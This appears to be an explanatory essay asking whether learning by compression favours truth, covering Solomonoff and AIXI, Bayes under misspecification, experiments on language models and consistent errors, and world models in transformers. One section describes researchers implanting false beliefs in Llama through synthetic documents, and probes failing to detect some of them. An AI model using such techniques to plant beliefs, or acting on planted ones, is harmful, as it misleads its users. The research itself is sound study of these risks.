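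When a learner also chooses actions, more data may not correct a bad choice of language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed this for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to pick the actions it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI has no invariance theorem because it doesn't explore enough, and it can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. If its prior makes walking into the vault look disastrous, it will never walk in and find out. Leike and Hutter mention adding an explicit drive to explore as one remedy.

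### When every candidate is false

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the true process is on the learner's list of candidates. The lists that people can use in practice are short and usually omit it. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, showed that Bayesian and description-length methods can then fail to settle on the best candidate on the list, however much data they have.

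An invented example shows how this can happen. A learner has to label cases "yes" or "no", and one case in five is hard. A good rule gets every easy case right and 60% of the hard ones, so it is wrong 8% of the time. There is also an endless list of poor rules that get every easy case right, but each in effect tosses its own coin on every hard case, so each is wrong 10% of the time. The learner assumes that a rule is equally likely to be wrong on every case, which is false because all these rules make mistakes only on hard cases.

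After 1,000 cases, about 200 of them hard, the good rule has made about 80 mistakes, which take about 400 bits to record under the learner's assumption. A poor rule has a $2^{-200}$ chance of getting all 200 hard cases right, so one of the first $2^{200}$ or so poor rules will probably have a perfect record. Stating which one takes a little over 200 bits, and it has no mistakes to record. Its total is about half that of the good rule, so the learner selects it. The rule then gets half of the next hard cases wrong. As more data arrive, the learner moves from one lucky rule to another and never settles on the good one.

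This result depends on the false assumption about mistakes. A learner told which cases were hard could record 80 mistakes among 200 cases in about 194 bits, and would choose the good rule.

The learner's predictions can look excellent in the meantime. Sterkenburg gives a version of the guarantee that holds on every sequence, whether or not any candidate is true. If we score predictions by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a mixture never does worse than any of its candidates by more than a fixed amount. In the example, the mixture puts nearly all its probability on one outcome in easy cases and splits it about evenly in hard ones. It loses about 200 bits in total, against the good rule's 400, even though the rules it gives the most weight make more mistakes than the good rule.

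Grünwald and van Ommen found the same kind of failure in ordinary statistics, and suggested a repair, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They fitted linear models that assume equally noisy data throughout to data in which some points were noisier than others. As the sample grew, Bayes' rule put its weight on models with more and more parameters. Their repair raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which they call the learning rate:

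$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)^{\eta}$$

The learner now minimises $L(H) + \eta\,L(D \mid H)$, measured in bits. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the usual criterion, and a smaller $\eta$ gives the data less weight relative to the prior. If we set $\eta$ to 0.2 in the example, the good rule's total falls to about 80 bits. The perfectly lucky rule's total is still over 200 bits, and rules that were only partly lucky total at least 86, so the learner chooses the good rule.

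Their method, SafeBayes, learns $\eta$ from the data and tends to make it small when the ordinary calculation fails to concentrate on models that agree in their predictions. They describe the results on their regression data as quite encouraging. A smaller $\eta$ also makes the learner depend more on the language used to write the hypotheses. If the good rule took 300 bits to state, with $\eta$ at 0.2 it would need more than 50,000 cases to overtake its partly lucky rivals.

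## Do language models favour true statements over consistent false ones?

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, but companies do train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it false, yet they get many facts right. One proposed explanation is that training compresses the text, and that the truth compresses better than errors do.

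### Prediction as compression

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a character, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss. The loss is the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

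As explained in Section 1, a probability $P$ corresponds to a codeword of $-\log_2 P$ bits. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how arithmetic coding turns any such model into a working compressor, and how a compressor can serve as a predictor. Training a model to predict text therefore trains it to compress text. The paper also reports that large language models trained only on text were competitive with standard compressors even on images and audio.

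The loss is only part of a description length, though. In the notation of Section 1 it is $L(D \mid H)$, the bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the bits for the parameters count too. At 16 bits each, 86 million parameters take up 172 megabytes, and ordinary training doesn't penalise that size. A network that memorised its whole training text would have almost no loss on it. So if networks tend to find short descriptions of their data, something other than the loss must cause this.

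### A bias towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for such a push in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, and so $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions that a network could compute. They set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. To measure a function's complexity $K(f)$, they used how well its list of 128 answers compresses. The probability of a function fell off exponentially with its complexity:

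$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This looks much like the simplicity prior $2^{-L}$, although nobody had designed it into the networks.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit all the training answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the test. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that the bias towards simple functions was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

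Even the weakened networks gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. Complex functions together still had most of the probability, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. In the ordinary networks, the bias towards simple functions almost exactly cancels this growth, so simple and complex functions, as groups, are about equally likely before training.

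These networks are tiny, but transformers, the design that language models use, seem to have a similar bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews several studies that found this bias, including one in which transformers favoured simple functions more than an older design did. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which the bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn from. But the bias can also depend on training. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers only on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous three. When the transformers were given sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before, they still used the previous three to predict the next.

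A function's simplicity is defined by how it maps inputs to outputs, without reference to truth. For a language model, both the inputs and the outputs are text.

### Scattered errors and one consistent error

Suppose a corpus contains both right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The right answers all follow from a few rules. If the wrong answers are unrelated slips, a learner has to memorise them one by one, which takes many bits. If they all follow from one mistaken rule, the learner can store that rule in about as few bits as the correct one. Krestnikov (2026) proposed in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* that a language model should therefore favour the truth over scattered errors, but not over a consistent false system. Similarly, the agreement of C. I. Lewis's witnesses (Section 2) is impressive because false witnesses would probably tell different stories, unless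 they had all learned the same one.

Krestnikov tested this by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. One problem is to simplify $3(2x + 5) - 4x$, which equals $2x + 15$. In the scattered condition, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip, which might give $2x + 11$. In the consistent condition, wrong solutions to the same type of problem all make the same error. If the rule is $a(b + c) = ab + c$, the answer becomes $2x + 5$. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with both a correct solution and a wrong one. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

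Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct answer to each problem, out of the total it gives to that answer and every wrong answer the corpus generator could have produced. A model that has learned the mathematics but has no bias towards correct or wrong answers should score 50%, matching the corpus, in which half the answers are correct.

A perfect compressor would also score 50%. If nothing in a problem indicates whether the next answer will be right or wrong, the shortest code on average comes from giving half the probability to the right answer and half to wrong ones, whatever the wrong answers look like. A model that gave the correct answer 59% probability on every problem would use about 0.024 bits more per problem than necessary. So a preference for the truth has to come from compressing this corpus imperfectly, for example because a network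 reproduces rules more accurately than slips.

With scattered errors, the share for the largest model in the main experiment, at 86 million parameters, was 59.0% on the main corpus and 59.4% on the second, a real but modest preference for the correct answer. The smaller models, in order of size from 3.5 to 26 million parameters, scored 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% on the main corpus. A model that hasn't learned the mathematics also scores below 50%, so these low scores don't show that small models favour errors. On a related corpus with no wrong answers, where the ideal is 100%, the smallest model scored 64% and the largest 99.7%.

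When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, the models no longer preferred the correct ones. On the second corpus the 86-million-parameter model scored 50.1%, and the result stayed close to 50% across almost every size, network design and corpus that Krestnikov tried. When the false rule was also more common than the correct one, the models preferred the false rule. With four false solutions for every correct one, the smallest model gave the correct solution the higher probability in only 9.6% of comparisons.

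A language model can favour the correct answer even when errors are more common in its training corpus, if the errors differ from one another. When each problem had four different errors and one correct answer, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, whereas matching the corpus would have given it 20%. The errors together received most of the probability, but it was split among them, so the correct answer was still the most likely single answer.

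The evidence is more mixed when the models have to solve new problems. In a larger experiment of this kind, the training runs covered less than half of the corpus. An 86-million-parameter model scored 45.5% against scattered errors, while two models of a newer design, with 418 and 474 million parameters, scored 56.8% and 54.9%. A 413-million-parameter model of the older design averaged 51.2% over two training runs (52.3% and 50.1%), which is too close to 50% to show whether it had a preference. The differences may be due to model size, design, or how much mathematics each model learned.

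### An error with a pattern

If a model favours true answers over scattered errors because it can't predict the errors, giving them a pattern should weaken that preference. Krestnikov created false answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed numbers to the correct product. A digit calculated from the problem determined which number to add, so the errors looked varied but a model could learn to predict them.

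When the errors followed a learnable pattern, the 474-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when they had no pattern. The share rose back to about 50% when the choice of error depended on three digits, a pattern the models barely learned. This is probably the best evidence that a model's ability to predict an error matters more than how varied the errors look. Krestnikov also tested the learnable pattern in models of up to about three billion parameters.

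A share below 50% doesn't show that the model preferred the false side, because it typically gave the correct answer about twice the probability of the false answer that the pattern selected. The rest of the false side's probability went to other wrong answers, so the model had only partly learned the pattern. The two corpora also contained different problems, and the model may have been less confident of the correct answers in one of them. Krestnikov reports the change but treats its cause as uncertain.

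### What the first version got wrong

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made stronger claims. It relied mainly on a pairwise score, the percentage of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. The 86-million-parameter model scores 87.4% on the main corpus, 37 points above chance, while the share is only 9 points above chance.

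The pairwise score is misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. A model with no preference for truth might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. The correct answer is more likely than each wrong one, so the pairwise score is 100%. This problem doesn't arise with one consistent false rule, because there is only one wrong answer, and the finding of no preference still held.

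Krestnikov's most interesting early claim was that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the falsehood. To test it, he had given each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Every added rule makes the false system longer. These are the results for the smallest model:

| False rules per problem type | Pairwise score | Share for the correct answer |
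|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The pairwise score rises steeply, but only because more rules split the false probability into smaller pieces. The share doesn't rise, and it didn't rise in a new experiment either, where the false systems ranged from a single rule to a length setting of 64. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, from the shortest system to the longest. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and the supporting evidence from a standard compression program, which had seemed to show that models preferred the truth more when the errors compressed worse.

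The 55.6% result is the one exception to the finding about consistent errors. In this experiment the correct answer beat a single false rule at every model size, by 5.6 to 13 points. If description length determined the outcome, the shortest falsehood should have been the hardest to beat, but here it was the easiest. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title does, namely that sufficiently large networks give somewhat more probability to the truth than to errors they can't predict, but usually no more than to a single consistent error. Krestnikov now presents compression as only one possible interpretation of that contrast.

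### Adding the rest of the world

Outside a mathematics exercise, a false rule for multiplication would conflict with observations, such as a count of the objects in five rows of ten. Real text records many observations like this, so perhaps a large corpus provides a constraint that these small ones lack.

Krestnikov's first version added counts that contradicted the false rule $a \times b = a \times (b - 1)$. For example, the rule predicts that ten rows of five contain 40 items, and the corpus reported that somebody had counted 50. These counts made almost no difference to how the models judged ordinary problems. The rule is always wrong by exactly $a$, so a model can learn the rule and the size of its error together with few extra bits. In another condition, each failed prediction came with a different excuse, which should have taken many more bits to store, but the pairwise score on ordinary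 problems was still 48.2%. Apparently the models learned what to write after a failed prediction without changing how they multiplied.

Tying the false calculations to checks in other areas of mathematics worked better. The pairwise score rose to 70.9% in the smallest model and 60.5% in the largest, but Krestnikov measured no share for this condition, and the withdrawn results are a reason not to rely on the score alone. He also tested real text by replacing names and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, models trained on the altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals, with pairwise scores between 45.9% and 48.7%. But these models were trained on only about 20,000 paragraphs, which may well be too few for a consistent substitution to contradict anything else in the text.

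A model already trained on much of the internet gives a better test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims included invented recent events, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, subtle technical errors about Roman concrete, and an inverse cube law of gravity.

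They tested whether the model would use a claim as well as repeat it. After training it on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. For most kinds of claim, the model kept the false belief throughout these tests. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, did not abandon the implanted claims when it had more time to think.

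Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more brittle. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to detect a property such as truth. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false, except in the case of the most blatant falsehoods.

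A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. Slocum and colleagues searched for any single direction in its activations that separated the false claims from true statements. They could detect most of the false claims, but none of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five dated before. Even a successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe can detect that difference instead.

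So the wider corpus does seem to constrain the model, but unevenly. A golfer's decision has few consequences, so training can change what a model believes about it while leaving nearly everything else alone. A different law of gravity would change the orbits of the planets and the length of the year, and no set of 40,000 documents can revise everything the model has learned about those. This is close to what coherentists meant by beliefs supporting one another, and it protects well-connected truths but not isolated ones.

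A good compressor can also avoid the conflict by using the false law only where it helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting the inverse cube law saves 5 bits in each of 40,000 new documents but adds 3 bits to each of 100,000 older passages. Applied everywhere, the law saves 200,000 bits and adds 300,000, a net increase of 100,000. But if the model can distinguish the new documents from the older passages, it can store a note to use the inverse cube law only in texts like the new ones. If the note takes 1,000 bits, the model still saves 199,000 bits overall. The model that used the false law in one setting and rejected it in another may have done something like this. One of the features behind the stricter probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, which would be consistent with this explanation.

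Later work suggests that it takes a lot of training to make such a belief hold. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept any facts given in a tagged block at the start of the prompt. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the facts, but the models gave up these beliefs under repeated push-back more easily than beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, and that checking whether it really believes the claim is as hard as checking any other belief.

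### How a direction for truth can arise

If a model can save bits by identifying texts that use a false law of gravity, it can also save bits by identifying texts that are unreliable in general. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that this is why researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They hypothesise that false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

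They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This evidence is rather indirect, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article could have two certain-false events simply because it correctly reports that two meetings did not take place.

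The toy model is more convincing. Each training example has the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has worked out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict the last answer better. When there are many possible answers, the saving approaches

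$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1 - \rho)\log_2(1 - \rho)$$

bits per example, which is one bit when half of the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Transformers trained on such data went through two stages. When 99% of the data was correct, they memorised the right answers within about 1,000 training steps, and at first predicted them even after a false pair. After about 7,500 steps, true and false examples suddenly became separable by a single direction inside the network. At about the same time, the models became less confident of the correct answer after a falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out a mechanism for a simplified version. The network retrieves its stored answer for "capital of France" and compares it with the answer in the text. The two signals largely cancel if the answers match, and both remain if they don't. A later step rescales the activations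 to a standard size, which turns this difference into a direction that a probe can find and makes the network more confident after a true statement.

Something similar happens in Llama 3 8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Two false sentences before a question cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5, compared with two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues pushed the model's activations along its truth direction, the probability of the correct answer tended to recover. They don't claim that large models use the same mechanism as the toy model.

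In the toy model, "true" means only that an answer is the usual one for its subject in the training data. If nearly every text had Lyon as the capital of France, the same process would produce the same direction, with Lyon on the true side. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true after enough documents had repeated them. Such a truth direction helps identify statements that differ from the usual claims in the training text, which is useful when the text is mostly right.

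In large models, the truth direction also varies with the task and the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it appears in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning tasks. They also found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes how well a probe works on other tasks.

Training on more text might solve this, because a larger corpus contains more evidence against popular errors. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3, a family of models whose developers published many snapshots from training. They showed each snapshot statements labelled true or false, where the true ones sounded true and the false ones sounded false. Then they asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and about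 common misconceptions. The labelled examples fit two rules equally well, "say what is true" and "say what sounds true", and only the later questions distinguish them.

The models switched back and forth between the two rules throughout training, even after trillions of tokens, rather than moving steadily from the second to the first. Meanwhile, their loss and their scores on standard tests remained stable. Averaging several training snapshots reduced the switching but didn't eliminate it. Larger models did better overall but still switched on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which one a model uses. If so, the corpus contained what the models needed to tell true statements from merely plausible ones, but whether they used it depended on when training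 stopped.

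## Do networks that predict well contain the process that produced their data?

If we can't tell from a language model's loss which rule the model follows, good prediction may be a poor guide to what is inside a network. This is hard to study with text because nobody can write down the process that produced it, so researchers have used streets, board games and planetary orbits, where they know the process exactly.

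### Near-perfect prediction from nothing

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until every column is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A program that names columns at random stores nothing about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, any column it names is legal in more than 99% of positions.

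The program looks good because two positions usually allow the same next move, and the difference between them may not matter until hundreds of moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression score measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Their distinction score measures whether it correctly distinguishes the continuations allowed after histories that lead to different states. A model can be right about nearly every next step and still score badly, although one that was right about every possible next step would score perfectly on both.

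### What a capable agent must have learned

There are theoretical reasons to expect a system that acts to learn more about the process that produced its data than one that only predicts. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study what an agent that sees part of its environment and makes one decision must have learned if it still decides well after someone changes the environment, for example by moving objects or adding noise. They prove that anyone who has the agent's best policy for each of a large set of such changes can work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities.

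The proof recovers only the variables that affect the agent's success, directly or through others. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also allows for some finely tuned exceptions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak causal links.

This is encouraging for the vault example. The diamond's position and the presence of a screen both affect the video, so a system that could keep the video looking good after any change to either would need to model both. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the system's actions change the vault.

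Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

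$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely, so if its choice flips when $k$ reaches about 30, the door opens on about 30% of pulls.

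With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. With 5,001 steps it is at most about 0.011. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If $P$ is 0.001, the bound at 51 steps is about 0.0067, nearly seven times $P$. An agent could therefore be very capable and still have learned almost nothing about an event as rare as a theft. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

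They tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

"Contain" has a weaker sense here than in Li and colleagues' definition in Section 1, which requires a simple read-out of a network's internal state. This procedure gives the agent a long series of goals and calculates the model from its choices. The agent must have the information, but it need not store it in a form that is simple to read out or use it to plan. The original theorem also requires the agent to see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that requirement and extends the result to less general agents. No such extension can help a learner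 distinguish two hidden states that give the same observations whatever it does.

### A city with impossible streets

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points of real taxi rides. They turned each ride into a list of turns, such as "north, east", and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next turn. One model was trained only on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

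All three models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time. For pairs of places that it had not seen together, the first model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. A probe could usually read the current intersection from the models' activations, which many researchers would take as evidence of a map. The new scores were much lower:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
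|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores can be partly explained even if the model had learned the true map. A model that had learned the map, and also that drivers take the shortest way, would rule out many turns that are legal but wasteful. The poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from a street corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver got to the corner.

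Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when no true one would fit. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes made with an accurate map.

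The faults mattered when a driver had to leave the planned route. In one test, the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

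The difference probably comes from the data. Random walks go everywhere, so they include what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest paths leave out. The same researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games scored badly on both measures and one trained on synthetic games scored well.

### From ellipses to forces

A network could also contain a model of its data and fail to use it for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

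$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9999$). They then trained it a little further to predict forces, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five samples of simulated galaxies, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers in each sample. The program found a different formula for each sample, including one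 that made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

This test may be partly unfair, because the path of a planet much lighter than its sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Even a network that had learned Newton's laws might therefore get the size of the force wrong. But it should still have made the force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas did.

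Experiments with Othello hint at what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues further trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move and lost the rest. The researchers also gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few of them. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to two games that had reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, while one without that earlier training scored 0.71.

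In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) recovered much more of the physics. They first looked for faults in the original set-up, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network therefore had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear read-out of position from the token representations had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a network that represents position poorly can hardly learn a law about distance.

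Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from errors. Predictions improved, but the networks still didn't represent forces precisely. That changed when the researchers limited how much of the past a network could see:

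| Positions the network can see | Read-out of force ($R^2$) | Read-out of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If $\vec{r}_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$, $\vec{a}_t$ is its acceleration and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

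The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and only the last depends on gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the path, so it has to calculate something like the acceleration. With 100 positions it can fit the ellipse, and it then predicts better because noise in many positions partly averages out.

So the network that predicted better had the less Newtonian representation, but it wasn't wrong about the orbits. A single planet around a fixed sun moves in an ellipse, so Kepler's model and Newton's make the same predictions on these data. If a second planet pulled on the first, Newton's law would still apply, but the ellipse would be only approximate. The experiment was also simpler than the original, with the sun fixed at the centre and its strength of gravity always the same. And the researchers found the forces with probes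 trained to look for them, so they had to know the answer in advance.

### Do large models converge on one picture of reality?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the reality that produces them.

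"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why networks might develop similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best one. Third, many representations may fit the same data, but if networks prefer simple ones, and larger networks do so more strongly, they should end up with similar ones.

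Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. They consider networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Such a network ends up giving two observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

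up to a constant, where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If rain and umbrellas occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 8$, whether the network learns from pictures or from sentences.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this proof strictly holds only when observations preserve all the information about the world. The vault violates this main assumption, since a diamond and a screen showing a diamond look the same to the camera. Many networks that learn from the same camera may well converge, but their agreement is not independent evidence of what is in the vault.

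To test convergence on real data, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

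Much of the later debate is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance on some measures. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded the scores for unrelated pictures and captions. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. For one of these, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours, which suggests that the networks became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

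Even the agreement between vision and language models may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the agreement score based on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly enlarged sets, so the measure still worked at that scale. The agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

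Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Their agreement with vision models levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tightened the criterion in another way, by requiring two models' similarities to match more closely. One tenfold tightening cut the number of model pairs with significant overall agreement from 196 of the 204 tested to 123.

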